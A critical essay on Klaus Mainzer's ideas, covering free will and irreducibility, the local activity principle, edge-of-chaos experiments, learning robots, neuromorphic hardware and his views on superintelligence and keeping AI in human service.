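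Mainzer is wrong to infer chance from unpredictability. His own examples, the planets and the automata, are deterministic, so the same start always leads to the same result. Their output may look random, but so does the output of a computer's random-number generator, which follows a fixed rule. He needs a source of real chance in the brain. One candidate is the synapse, which often fails to release its chemical signal when a pulse arrives. Neuroscientists model these failures as random, but it is an open question whether they are truly undetermined or only depend on details that nobody has measured.

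Even real chance might not give people more control over their choices. Suppose someone finds a wallet and is undecided about returning it, and a random event in one synapse tips the decision. The person seems to have no more control over the outcome than if earlier causes had fixed it. The philosopher Robert Kane replies that a person who is torn has reasons for both options, so either choice is that person's own. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies mostly on the person's reasons, and chance adds only that the other choice was open.

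Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think that people who act on their own reasons are free, even in a deterministic world. They would reject Mainzer's starting point that determinism abolishes responsibility. Prediction in itself does not seem to threaten freedom either. If an honest person finds a wallet, a friend who knows of that honesty may be certain that the wallet will be returned, but we would not call the person unfree for that reason.

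Irreducibility supports a more modest conclusion, which Wolfram drew in 2002. If there is no shortcut through a person's deliberation, nobody, including that person, can know the decision without going through equivalent steps. This may explain why our choices feel open until we make them. But irreducibility does not seem to be enough for free will, since nobody attributes free will to rule 110, which is probably irreducible too.

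Mainzer's argument works against the kind of prediction the police in the film need, which is exactly who will do what and when. It is weaker against statistical forecasts of behaviour, such as an insurer's, because these don't require tracking anyone's neurons.

### Marciszewski's question

Marciszewski wondered how much of the mind Mainzer takes to be computation. In his reconstruction, Mainzer holds that Wolfram's automata capture the kind of nonlinear activity found in the brain, and that since these automata are equivalent to universal Turing machines, brains are too. Marciszewski admitted that he was guessing at the claim about the brain. If he guessed correctly, the brain is computable in the strict sense, and Mainzer's "not computable" can only mean that there is no shortcut or that forecasting is impractical.

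Marciszewski doubted that this picture accounts for mathematical creativity. His test case was a theorem about a very fast-growing function that the logician George Boolos discussed in 1987. The proof takes about a page in second-order logic, which allows statements about sets of numbers as well as single numbers. In first-order logic, which allows statements only about single numbers, the number of symbols needed is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with more than 64,000 twos. A machine can easily check the short proof, but finding it requires inventing the right concepts. Marciszewski quoted Christoph Benzmüller and Manfred Kerber, who in 2001 considered it "unrealistic" to expect a program to guess those concepts. He left open whether human insight is a hidden algorithm or something else.

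In 2022 Benzmüller and three colleagues reported that automated provers could find short proofs of variants of Boolos's problem after people supplied a single piece of shorthand, and AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. Machines' past failures are therefore no longer a reason to think that insight cannot be algorithmic. These results do not show that Boolos's brain used an algorithm, so Marciszewski's question about the mind remains open, but his example no longer supports either answer.

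### The local activity principle

Automata show that simple rules can produce complicated patterns, but not which physical components can do so. Mainzer worked on this problem with Chua, who is known for his theory of nonlinear circuits. In *The Universe as Automaton*, Mainzer and Chua (2012) set out to go beyond Wolfram's numerical experiments by treating automata as complex systems. In *Local activity principle*, Mainzer and Chua (2013) proposed a general cause of complex patterns, the ability of a single element to amplify small signals using energy from a power source.

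The definition uses energy. Mainzer (2026), in *Self-organisation of complex dynamical systems*, considers an element at rest in an equilibrium state, adds a small input i(t), such as a current, and lets v(t) be the resulting small change in voltage. The energy that the element has taken from the signal by time T is

w(T) = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) i(t) dt.

The element is locally active if some small signal makes w(T) negative at some time T, which means the element has given back more energy than it received. Otherwise it is locally passive. The calculation starts with no stored energy, because even a passive element could release energy it had stored earlier.

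A resistor can amplify a signal if its current falls as the voltage rises. For example, a resistor with a slope of −1 millisiemens, or −1 milliampere per volt, consumes 5 milliwatts when a power supply holds it at 1 volt and 5 milliamperes. If a signal then alternates the voltage by +0.1 and −0.1 volts, the current changes by 0.1 milliamperes in the opposite direction, and the signal power is 0.1 V × (−0.1 mA) = −10 microwatts. An ordinary resistor with a slope of +1 millisiemens would absorb 10 microwatts from the signal, whereas this one adds 10 microwatts to it. The resistor still consumes power overall, because it uses 1.1 × 4.9 = 5.39 milliwatts half the time and 0.9 × 5.1 = 4.59 milliwatts the other half, an average of 4.99. The power supply provides the energy for the amplification. In Mainzer's comparison, a battery provides this energy for a transistor, and glucose provides it for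 a neuron.

The central theorem concerns reaction–diffusion systems, in which identical cells each follow their own chemistry or circuit equations and exchange material or charge with their neighbours by diffusion. If the cells are strictly locally passive, the whole medium settles into one uniform state and no pattern can form. Earlier accounts, which Mainzer attributes to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and the chemist Ilya Prigogine, required only nonlinearity and a source of energy for patterns to form. The theorem improves on these accounts because a circuit can have both and still form no pattern. Researchers can also test a cell's equations for local activity without simulating the whole medium.

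Mainzer concludes that local activity is "the origin of complexity", but the theorem shows only that local activity is necessary for a pattern to form. It is not sufficient, since an amplifier on its own is locally active and forms no pattern. He also writes that the theory can predict complex behaviour precisely, but it only identifies the range of conditions in which patterns are possible. Finding out what happens within that range still requires solving or simulating the equations.

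Mainzer and Chua also claim more than the proof establishes. They find local activity in the early universe and consider applications to financial and social systems. *Local activity principle* (2013), a chapter with the same title as their book, says that "in any case" the driving causes of complexity are locally active elements or agents. To apply the definition to a market, one would first have to say which market quantities correspond to voltage and current, and why their product should behave like energy.

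### Chua's edge of chaos

Chua uses the phrase "edge of chaos" for a cell that is locally active but stable when alone, so that it returns to rest after a small disturbance. Connecting such cells by diffusion can make them unstable, which is surprising because diffusion normally evens out differences.

Turing discovered the effect in 1952, and a small example of our own shows how it works. Let x and y be the amounts by which two substances in a cell differ from their resting values:

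dx/dt = x − 2y

dy/dt = 2x − 2y.

Substance x promotes both itself and y, while y suppresses x. In a single cell, y wins and every disturbance dies out. Now put two such cells side by side and let only y pass between them, at a rate of 2 times the difference in y. If u and v are the differences between the cells in x and y, then

du/dt = u − 2v

dv/dt = 2u − 6v.

These equations have a solution that grows at a rate of about 0.37, so a tiny difference between the cells doubles roughly every 1.9 units of time. The difference grows because the cell with more x loses part of the y that would have held x back. In real chemistry, nonlinear effects eventually stop the growth and leave one cell high and the other low. Nothing in this example is chaotic, so the name is misleading. The mathematician Stephen Smale later constructed two nonlinear cells that are each "dead" alone but pulse forever once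 diffusion connects them.

An electronic component can be in the same condition. *Analysis and Design of Bio-Inspired Circuits with Locally-Active Memristors*, by Ascoli, Demirkol and colleagues, studies a niobium oxide memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on its past. At 0.85 volts it can carry 0.62, 17.4 or 145 milliamperes. The middle state lies where the current-voltage curve has a negative slope, and it is unstable, but a 50-ohm resistor in series and a supply of 1.72 volts make it stable. The component's stability therefore depends on the circuit around it as well as on the component itself.

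### Langton's edge of chaos, and two tests

The computer scientist Christopher Langton had earlier used the phrase in a different sense. He measured an automaton's rule by λ, which for cells with two states is the share of 1s in the rule table. Rule 110 has five 1s among eight results, so its λ is 0.625, although Langton did not intend the measure for such small tables. As λ rises from 0 towards one half, automata on average first freeze, then form repeating patterns, then long-lived complex ones, and finally become apparently chaotic. Langton suggested that complex computation is most likely near the transition to chaos, since a computer must both store and transmit information.

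In 1988 Norman Packard reported evidence for this. He used a genetic algorithm, which copies, mixes and mutates the most successful candidates over many generations, to develop automata for a majority task. The whole row had to turn to 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and otherwise to 0s. Each cell's update depended on seven cells, so a rule table had 128 entries. After 100 generations the rules clustered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the two transitions to chaos.

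Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, could not reproduce this. They ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 rules over 100 generations each time, and tested every rule on 300 random starting rows of 149 cells. The rules' λ values clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near the transitions. This is partly because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule with many more 0s than 1s in its table will wrongly reduce the number of 1s in some rows where they are the majority, so a good rule should have λ near one half. The best rules scored about 0.95, while a rule designed by hand, with λ exactly one half, scored about 0.98. Rules also drifted towards one half when the researchers switched selection off, because most possible rules have λ near that value.

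This removes Packard's evidence but does not refute Langton. Mitchell and colleagues did not have all of Packard's settings and could not explain why their results differed from his. They also recognised that the majority task is a poor test of any general link between λ and computing ability. A shorter companion paper by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, described a result more favourable to the general idea. Crutchfield and Karl Young had found that describing the series of values from the discrete population law requires a more powerful kind of grammar exactly at the point where chaos begins.

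Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, later tested whether models learn more from complex data. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the rows of different three-neighbour automata. They then froze each model, retrained only its input and output layers, and measured how well it learned puzzles with shapes and predicted moves in chess games. Models trained on more complex patterns generally did better. The correlation with complexity was 0.73 for easy puzzles, 0.39 for hard ones and 0.44 for chess, so complexity accounts for about half of the variation in performance on easy puzzles and less than a fifth on hard puzzles and chess.

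The term "edge of chaos" implies a peak at intermediate complexity, but the evidence for one is weaker. It comes largely from poor results for some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, which Zhang and colleagues suggest are too random to learn from. But rule 150 simply outputs 1 when the number of 1s among three cells is odd, and rule 105 outputs 1 when it is even, so both have a shortcut like that of rule 90. Odd-or-even problems are often hard for neural networks to learn, which could explain the poor results just as well. Zhang and colleagues also cite the 1993 experiment as support for the edge of chaos, although its conclusion was nearly the opposite.

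Neither experiment tested Chua's principle. A rule table has no voltage, current or power supply, and neither λ nor the complexity of a pattern measures whether a cell amplifies small signals. The theorem about passive cells would be true even if Langton were wrong, but it gives no reason to expect a cell on Chua's edge of chaos to be good at computing or learning.

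## From self-organising machines to his views on AI

Mainzer's case for self-organising machines starts from the failure of AI that consisted only of written rules to do many things that people find easy. His case does not depend on any edge of chaos.

### Written rules and skill

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if A, then B" and draws conclusions from them. Mainzer and Kahle (2022), in *Grenzen der KI* ("The limits of AI"), use flight connections to show how such rules work. The program stores direct flights from Lisbon to Frankfurt and from Frankfurt to Munich and Stuttgart. It also stores the rule that Y is reachable from X if there is a direct flight from X to Y, or to some Z from which Y is reachable. When a user asks whether Stuttgart is reachable from Lisbon, the program tries Frankfurt as Z and answers yes, although nobody entered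 that connection.

This works only for knowledge that someone can write down. Mainzer gives driving as a counterexample. A textbook can teach the first lessons as rules, but no situation in real traffic matches the textbook exactly, and a good driver needs practice and a feel for the car. In *The Embodied Mind*, Mainzer adds that experts rarely know which rules of thumb they follow, so programmers cannot simply ask them. Experts also use background knowledge that no rule book covers, as when a physician deciding whether to operate considers the patient's family, job and attitude to life. Much of this argument comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published a bestseller in 1972 on what computers cannot do.

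Mainzer and Kahle also object that rules can require too much computing time. Their example, the search for all possible flight connections, is a poor one, because an ordinary computer can work out which of 4,000 airports are reachable from which others in minutes. This takes at most about 4,000³, or 64 billion, simple steps. The missing knowledge is a more serious problem. Even so, they note that industry and medicine still use expert systems successfully, though few people now think of them as AI.

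The limits Dreyfus had found applied to programs that follow written rules, not to computers in general. Mainzer and Kahle point out that trained networks later overcame many of these limits, and advise caution about declaring what AI can never do. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities with the help of networks trained on driving data.

### Networks that learn

An artificial neural network consists of simple units that add up weighted signals from one another, and it learns by changing the weights. Mainzer regards such networks as complex systems. His clearest example is the network that the physicist John Hopfield modelled on a magnet in the early 1980s. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. Storing a pattern means setting the connection between two units to +1 if they have the same value in the pattern and to −1 if they differ.

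Suppose the network has stored (+1, +1, −1, −1) and receives the damaged version (+1, +1, +1, −1). The third unit's weighted input is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so it switches to −1, which restores the stored pattern. The other units' inputs agree with their present values, so they don't change. Hopfield assigned each state an energy, which here falls from 0 to −6. Mainzer compares this to a ball rolling into a valley. The stored pattern is an attractor, and no central controller directs the units towards it.

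Most of today's AI learns differently. A training program compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. In 2005 Mainzer listed this method, backpropagation, alongside Hebb's rule as a form of self-organisation. That stretches the term, because under Hebb's rule a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, whereas in backpropagation every change depends on a target for the whole network. Mainzer's argument against written rules still applies, since nobody writes down the skills that result. But his picture of order without a central controller fits Hopfield's network much better than it fits a chatbot.

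### A robot that learns from collisions

Mainzer also argues for embodied cognition, the view that knowledge and thought depend on a body acting in an environment. His simplest example is a wheeled robot with proximity and collision sensors. Whenever the robot hits something, the connections between its active proximity neurons and active collision neurons grow stronger, following Hebb's rule.

Mainzer gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are illustrative. Suppose that one collision neuron makes the robot turn away, and that it fires when its input reaches 1, which a bump is enough to cause. The proximity signal rises as an obstacle comes nearer and reaches 1 just before contact. It travels to the collision neuron through a connection of strength w, which starts at 0. If each bump adds 0.25 to w, w is 1 after four bumps. At the next obstacle, the proximity signal alone makes the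 collision neuron fire, and the robot turns away before touching anything. The robot avoids walls without a map or a rule about walls, which Mainzer calls "pre-rational intelligence".

The robot also keeps learning after it should have stopped. Both neurons are active every time it turns away, so w continues to grow. After another 200 obstacles w is about 10, and the robot turns when the proximity signal is only a tenth of its maximum. In a narrow corridor it might hardly move. A builder can prevent this by making the connection weaken slightly at each encounter.

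Mainzer's other examples rely even more on the body. A six-legged robot in Munich coordinates its steps through separate modules for each leg. Another robot, in Illinois, walks down a shallow slope using only gravity, inertia and the impact of its feet. Its gait is an attractor, a steady cycle that its motion settles into.

These examples support his view of movement. In 2005 he made the broader claim that categories, language and abstract thinking also develop through bodily interaction. This may be true of children, but chatbots have acquired a great deal of language without a body. In his chapter *Grenzen der KI*, which has the same title as his book with Kahle, Mainzer (2025) himself says that ChatGPT passes Turing's test in many fields, meaning that people cannot tell its answers from a person's.

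### Intelligence by degrees

The embodied robots suggest that intelligence need not resemble human thought, and Mainzer built this idea into his definition of intelligence. In the first edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz*, his best-known book on AI, Mainzer (2016) calls a system intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. Its degree of intelligence depends on how independent it is, how complex the problem is and how efficient its method is. He refers to his 2003 AI textbook for this approach. By this definition, stick insects, wolves, people, cars and factories all have some intelligence, and none of them needs consciousness for it.

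The definition avoids arguments about whether machines "really" think. However, it gives three scales and no way to combine them, so it does not determine whether a program that solves harder problems is more intelligent than one that needs less help. It also leaves out breadth, so a program that excels at one task may rank above a person who does many things well. The separate scales matter for the question in the book's subtitle of when the machines will take over, because machines can overtake people on one scale long before they do on another.

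The second edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mainzer, 2019) keeps the definition and adds a section on quantum computers and separate chapters on safety and responsibility. Mainzer now asks how people can defend their individual freedoms in a world of AI, and discusses China's social scoring and the competition between political systems.

### Black boxes and Mainzer's remedies

The 2019 edition also adds the complaint that nobody knows exactly what happens inside the "black boxes" of large neural networks. In 2025 Mainzer explains the problem in terms of his own theory. Statistical physics can describe overall trends in a network, but there may be so many parameters that nobody can find the local cause of a particular result. If a driverless car injures someone, a court may need to know that cause. This is awkward for the theory, because order parameters were supposed to make complex systems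 understandable, and here the large-scale description leaves out the cause people most need to know.

One of his remedies is causal learning, which combines statistics with experiments and known laws to identify causes. Suppose that doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. A network trained on their records may correctly predict that people who take the drug die more often, even if it saves lives. A trial that assigns the drug at random can show whether it does. Mainzer treats the problem of learning causes together with the black-box problem of explaining how a network works, but causal learning would not necessarily solve the second.

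Mainzer also distinguishes testing from verification. Testing finds some errors, while verification proves that a certain kind of error cannot occur. Even an image of only 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof could cover them all, but only if someone can state precisely what the network must do, which is much harder for "the car drives safely" than for "the output stays below 5".

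His most general remedy is hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with explicit rules and logic. In 2025 he recommended connecting machine learning to proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. This proposal has held up better than his argument for it, which was that ChatGPT could not do the simplest mathematics or write computer programs, and only guessed and recombined what it had stored. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a proof assistant can check, and they write large programs. In 2022 he and Kahle had been more careful, doubting that AI would ever find solutions as mathematicians do but not ruling it out.

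Mainzer's description of AI has also changed. The third edition of his book (Mainzer, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) presents AI as more than statistics and as "beginning to explain and make decisions".

### Neuromorphic computing

In his latest books, Mainzer also uses "hybrid AI" for a combination of digital, analogue and quantum hardware. He places it within neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on neurons and synapses. His practical argument is about energy. According to Lenzen's 2016 article *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?* ("Computers, cleverer than people?"), for which Mainzer gave an interview, a brain needs only about 20 watts, while a supercomputer uses as much electricity as a small town.

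Conventional computers separate memory from the processor, and moving data between them uses energy. Memristors can store a weight in their resistance and compute with it in the same place. Suppose two memristors have conductances of 2 and 3 millisiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The currents through them are 0.2 and 0.6 milliamperes, and a shared wire carries the sum, 0.8 milliamperes. The circuit has multiplied two inputs by two weights and added the results, which is the basic operation of a neural network. Neuromorphic chips can also save energy by working only when a signal arrives. *Neuromorphic Computing* (2026), a preprint essay, argues that such principles could be useful in AI beyond dedicated neuromorphic hardware.

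Mainzer himself links these devices to his theory of complexity. The description of *Local Activity Principle* in *Books*, TUM's list of his publications, presents memristors as a realisation of that principle. *Complex systems, artificial intelligence, and emerging technologies* (Mainzer, 2026) also moves from the dynamics of complex systems to innovation and AI.

Mainzer also makes a bolder theoretical argument in *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems* (2025), connecting neuromorphic hardware with analogue computing, which in theory overcomes the limits of Turing machines. In the 2025 chapter he supports this with results about neural networks. A network whose weights are whole numbers can compute only what a machine with a fixed, finite memory can. If the weights can be fractions, it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. If they can be any real numbers, it can compute more,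 as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1994.

The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. For example, the nth binary digit of a weight could be 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A network that could read these digits could determine whether any given program stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program. But the answers would already be in the weight rather than computed by the network, and nobody knows how to put them there.

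Noise makes the digits unreadable in any case. Reading the 20th binary digit requires an accuracy of about one part in a million, and the 1,000th about one part in 10³⁰¹, far beyond any physical device. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even arbitrarily small noise can reduce such networks to the power of machines with a fixed, finite memory, the lowest level in Mainzer's series. Digital computers have finite memories too, but an engineer can store another digit by adding a memory cell, whereas each further digit of an analogue weight requires halving the noise.

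Mainzer is therefore wrong to suggest that memristors could put this theoretical advantage into practice. He also cites Alfred Tarski's proof that certain questions about real numbers are decidable, although the corresponding questions about whole numbers are not. Tarski's method runs on an ordinary Turing machine, so the difference comes from the questions, not the hardware. Quantum computers do not exceed Turing's limits either, because a Turing machine can simulate them, even if slowly. The case for neuromorphic computing rests on energy and speed, and is reasonable without the claim that it could exceed those limits.

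### When do the machines take over?

In Lenzen's article, the computer scientist Helge Ritter firmly expects machines to become more intelligent than people. Mainzer agrees, though he gives no date, and says he believes everyone who knows the technology reaches this conclusion. He adds that people must keep algorithms under control before the development "blows up in our faces".

He also told Lenzen that he had once thought scientists might predict behaviour by solving equations for the brain. Now, he said, big-data algorithms that recognise patterns in behaviour are enough to predict it, and he found this frightening. He thereby conceded that his earlier defence of free will offers little protection against statistical forecasts.

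In 2016 and 2019, Mainzer's main point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was that it too would obey the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. This is true but not very reassuring, because people cannot solve Turing's unsolvable problems either, and a machine could stay within all these limits and still outdo every human being. The 2026 edition keeps the chapter title "From natural through artificial to superintelligence?". According to TUM, the book explains how AI is changing the world and how people can shape it so that it serves them.

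The demand that machines serve people is the most constant part of his view. In 2005 he wanted self-organising machines to be "service systems of mankind", and in all three editions he says AI must serve people. In the 2025 chapter he bases this demand on human dignity and autonomy as protected by democratic constitutions. He therefore answers the takeover question mainly by demanding that people decide what AI is for instead of waiting to see what it does.

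Service is a good aim, but it does not tell an engineer how to achieve it, and serving each user individually can harm users as a group. A navigation program may help each driver by suggesting a short cut through a village, but when thousands of drivers take it, the result is a traffic jam that nobody designed and no single driver caused. In Mainzer's terms, the jam is an unwanted case of emergence.

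### Avoiding unwanted emergence

Mainzer had proposed a way to deal with such cases in 2004, in *Was sind komplexe Systeme?* He first says of ventricular fibrillation that we can avoid unwanted emergence only by knowing the critical control parameters and staying away from them. Later in the lecture he extends this rule to technical systems that organise and repair themselves. He also warns that a computer built like a brain could develop "self-willed" dynamics that nobody can calculate in detail. Applying the rule to today's AI, or to superintelligence, is our inference.

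The rule works for the small robot. Let f be the share of the connection w that fades at each encounter. While the robot is still bumping into things, each bump adds 0.25 to w and removes f × w, so w approaches 0.25/f. If f is 0.25 or more, w never reaches 1 and the robot keeps bumping into walls. If f is 0.0625, the robot learns after five bumps, and w settles at 2, so that it turns at half the maximum signal. If f is close to zero, the robot ends up turning away at too weak a signal. The control parameter is f, its critical value is 0.25, and a builder can calculate both before switching the robot on.

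The rule is much harder to apply when many programs interact. Lenzen describes flash crashes, in which share prices fall by several per cent in a very short time for no apparent reason. The mathematician Ulrich Horst explains in the article that the people who write trading algorithms think alike, so the algorithms sometimes all do the same thing and amplify the movement. Even if each program works as intended, the crash is unwanted emergence in Mainzer's sense.

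Mainzer anticipated part of this in the 2004 lecture, where he expected communication among software agents to produce patterns whose order parameters shape what each agent does. Possible control parameters are the share of trading done by algorithms, how alike the algorithms are and how fast they react. But Horst's explanation gives no critical value for any of these. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far too quickly. Such a halt can stop a slide from becoming a crash even though nobody knows the critical value, so the word "only" in Mainzer's rule is too strong. Such a halt also fits his remark that complex systems need monitoring and control at several levels better than his emphasis on order without a central controller.

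Researchers could test the idea on teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They could gradually increase the number of agents, or the share of tasks for which no agent is responsible, and measure how often the team ignores a problem. A sudden change at a certain value, with large fluctuations just before it, would suggest a phase transition like the one in Kelso's finger experiments. A gradual change would suggest that the ordinary language of management is enough to describe what happens.

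For a single large network, the candidates include its size, its training data and the behaviour that training rewards. Developers can set all of these, but they do not know at which values a particular unwanted behaviour will appear. Examining the network's internal workings helps only to some extent, because researchers can explain parts of them but not the whole.

This supports Mainzer's complaint about black boxes and suggests that his strictest remedy, formal verification of a whole network and its causal processes, is a long way off. Monitoring is more practical and may help developers notice that something is going wrong, but it does not show them which control parameter to change.

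Mainzer's own view of prediction creates a further difficulty for the rule. If training a large network is computationally irreducible, developers may be able to find a critical value only by crossing it during training. They can still look for warning signs in smaller models, but that helps only if the large model changes in the same way as the small ones.
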